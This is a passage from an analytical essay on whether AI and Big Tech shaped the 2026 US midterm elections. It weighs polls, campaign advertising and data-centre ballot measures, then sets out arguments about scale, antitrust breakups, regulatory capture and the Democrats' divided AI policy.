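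But this is only a partial test of whether market power becomes political power. Leading the Future's best-known donors were investors and an OpenAI executive, whose wealth does not necessarily come from monopoly power. Meta, however, set up two super PACs of its own, as *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reported. The industry was also divided. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation, so some AI money backed the side that did well.

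Commentators disagree about how much concern over AI and Big Tech influenced the midterms. In *‘There Is One Fight’*, Koebler (2026) sees the result as a wholesale rejection of Silicon Valley's worldview. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim thinks AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

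The polls also seem to conflict, but their questions differed. Hashim and colleagues report that fewer than 0.5 percent of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centres as their most important issue. In These Times cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 56 percent called data centres a key issue in their vote for Congress. Respondents to the first poll had to name a single issue, while those in the second could say that data centres mattered alongside other issues. Someone worried about their electricity bill could answer "the cost of living" to the first and yes to the second.

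Candidates thought the subject would help them. The Tech Oversight Project found advertisements about holding technology companies accountable in 136 races, and by some estimates campaigns and their allies spent about $60 million on them. From 2020 to 2024, it counted only two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies. Campaigns usually test messages before paying to broadcast them, so the advertisements are good evidence of what their pollsters were finding, but not of how many votes the advertisements won.

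The In These Times campaigners also calculate that about half of the incumbents who took money from Palantir, a data analysis company, lost their seats. But Republicans lost all over the country, and the campaigners do not compare these incumbents with similar ones who took no Palantir money. Their example of Jimmy Gomez, a pro-technology California Democrat who lost to a progressive, is stronger evidence because a swing against Republicans cannot explain it.

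The clearest results came from the more than 30 ballot measures that passed to restrict data centres, because people voted directly on the subject. But data centres can raise local electricity bills, and someone who opposes one nearby may have no view on who dominates cloud computing. It is safe to say, as INET's summary does, that the elections exposed disenchantment, but it would be harder to show that voters wanted to reduce Big Tech's market power.

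The industry could keep its influence even after a bad election. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business gets its way most easily on technical questions that the public ignores. The industry's recent successes fit this argument quite well. Congress gave it research tax breaks in 2025 that it had sought for years, and Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Neither needed voters' approval. Data centres are a much harder issue for the industry because people can see them and notice their effect on electricity bills.

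### What Democrats could do

People who defend large technology firms can first argue that scale lowers the cost per user. Training a model costs about the same however many people use it, so a $10 billion model would cost $10 per user with a billion users but $100 with 100 million. Breaking up its developer could mean paying for the same work several times, or leaving it to competitors in China.

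They can also point to Big Tech's capital investment, which Jacobin's *Nobody Asked for AI* (2026) puts at $1 trillion since the AI boom began. The socialist magazine objects that the money could have gone to housing, medicines or renewable energy, and blames the spending on decisions by "concentrated capital" rather than demand. But Parramore and Lazonick had complained that companies like Apple gave cash to shareholders instead of investing it, so the industry deserves credit for investing now. Demand is real too, since Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than 14 times what it was a year earlier. The remaining objection is that a few executives decide what the country builds.

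Regulation can favor large companies, because a company with thousands of lawyers can cope with a new rule more easily than a start-up can. Politicians can also abuse legitimate powers, for example by threatening to break up a company for bad reasons. ITIF's *The Conservative Weaponization of Government Against Tech* (2024), from a think tank that often defends the industry, warns of conservatives who want to use "big government" to punish companies they accuse of suppressing speech.

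Courts have been cautious about breakups. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the government's attempt to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, ruling that the government had not proved Meta was still a monopoly given competition from TikTok and YouTube. Two months earlier another judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, despite having found that the company illegally kept a monopoly in search.

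Critics have a reasonable answer to the argument about scale. Glickman, Kak and West argue that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country more competitive. West (2026) also told a Senate committee that laws and policies had helped to concentrate control of AI in a small group of companies, so leaving them unchanged is also a policy choice. Scale explains why only a few firms can train the largest models, but not why a cloud company should also invest in the labs that rent from it. Congress could separate the two businesses, or require cloud companies to offer every lab the same terms, without reducing the size of any data centre.

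The laws most likely to pass are the tough safety standards Hashim expects, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. Such a law could prevent serious harm, but Rikap's objection in the Common Wealth report would still apply: "Regulating the technology is not regulating its monopolisation." Rikap wants a public research institution and wider access to data, including Big Tech's.

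Safety rules could help the largest labs by keeping out competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, a plan that Trump adviser David Sacks called "regulatory capture," according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). Critics of the industry make a similar charge against Sacks. Public Notice's *The tech industry will come to regret its embrace of Trump* cites a New York Times finding that Sacks had at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI, and notes that Trump's order against state AI laws mentions Sacks by name six times.

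Both men's interests are a reason to examine their proposals closely, but do not show that either proposal is wrong. The proposals' likely effects are a better basis for judging them. Amodei's plan applies to frontier labs, so it would spare most start-ups but could slow a smaller lab that was about to catch up. Blocking state laws would save both small companies and Big Tech money, but would leave people with less protection unless Congress replaced those laws.

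Democrats have not agreed on what they want. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that they were already putting forward competing bills before the election, and *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) suggests that the new majority may split. The party's hostility to the industry is also recent. Political Wire's *Democrats’ Sudden Revulsion Toward Big Tech* (2026) quotes an Atlantic article in which Michael Scherer recalls that Barack Obama went to Google's headquarters in 2007 to promise to use technology "to reach ever-expanding horizons." *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026) found Democratic leaders still reluctant to take up the fight in September 2026.

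The midterms may do some of both things that INET's summary mentions. A law that let the government block a dangerous model would seriously challenge the labs but leave Amazon, Microsoft and Google with the same share of the cloud. The campaigners in In These Times want Democrats to go further, with a tax on AI companies and guaranteed jobs for workers who fear automation will leave them behind. Both would need the signature of the president, whose super PAC took $25 million from the Brockmans.
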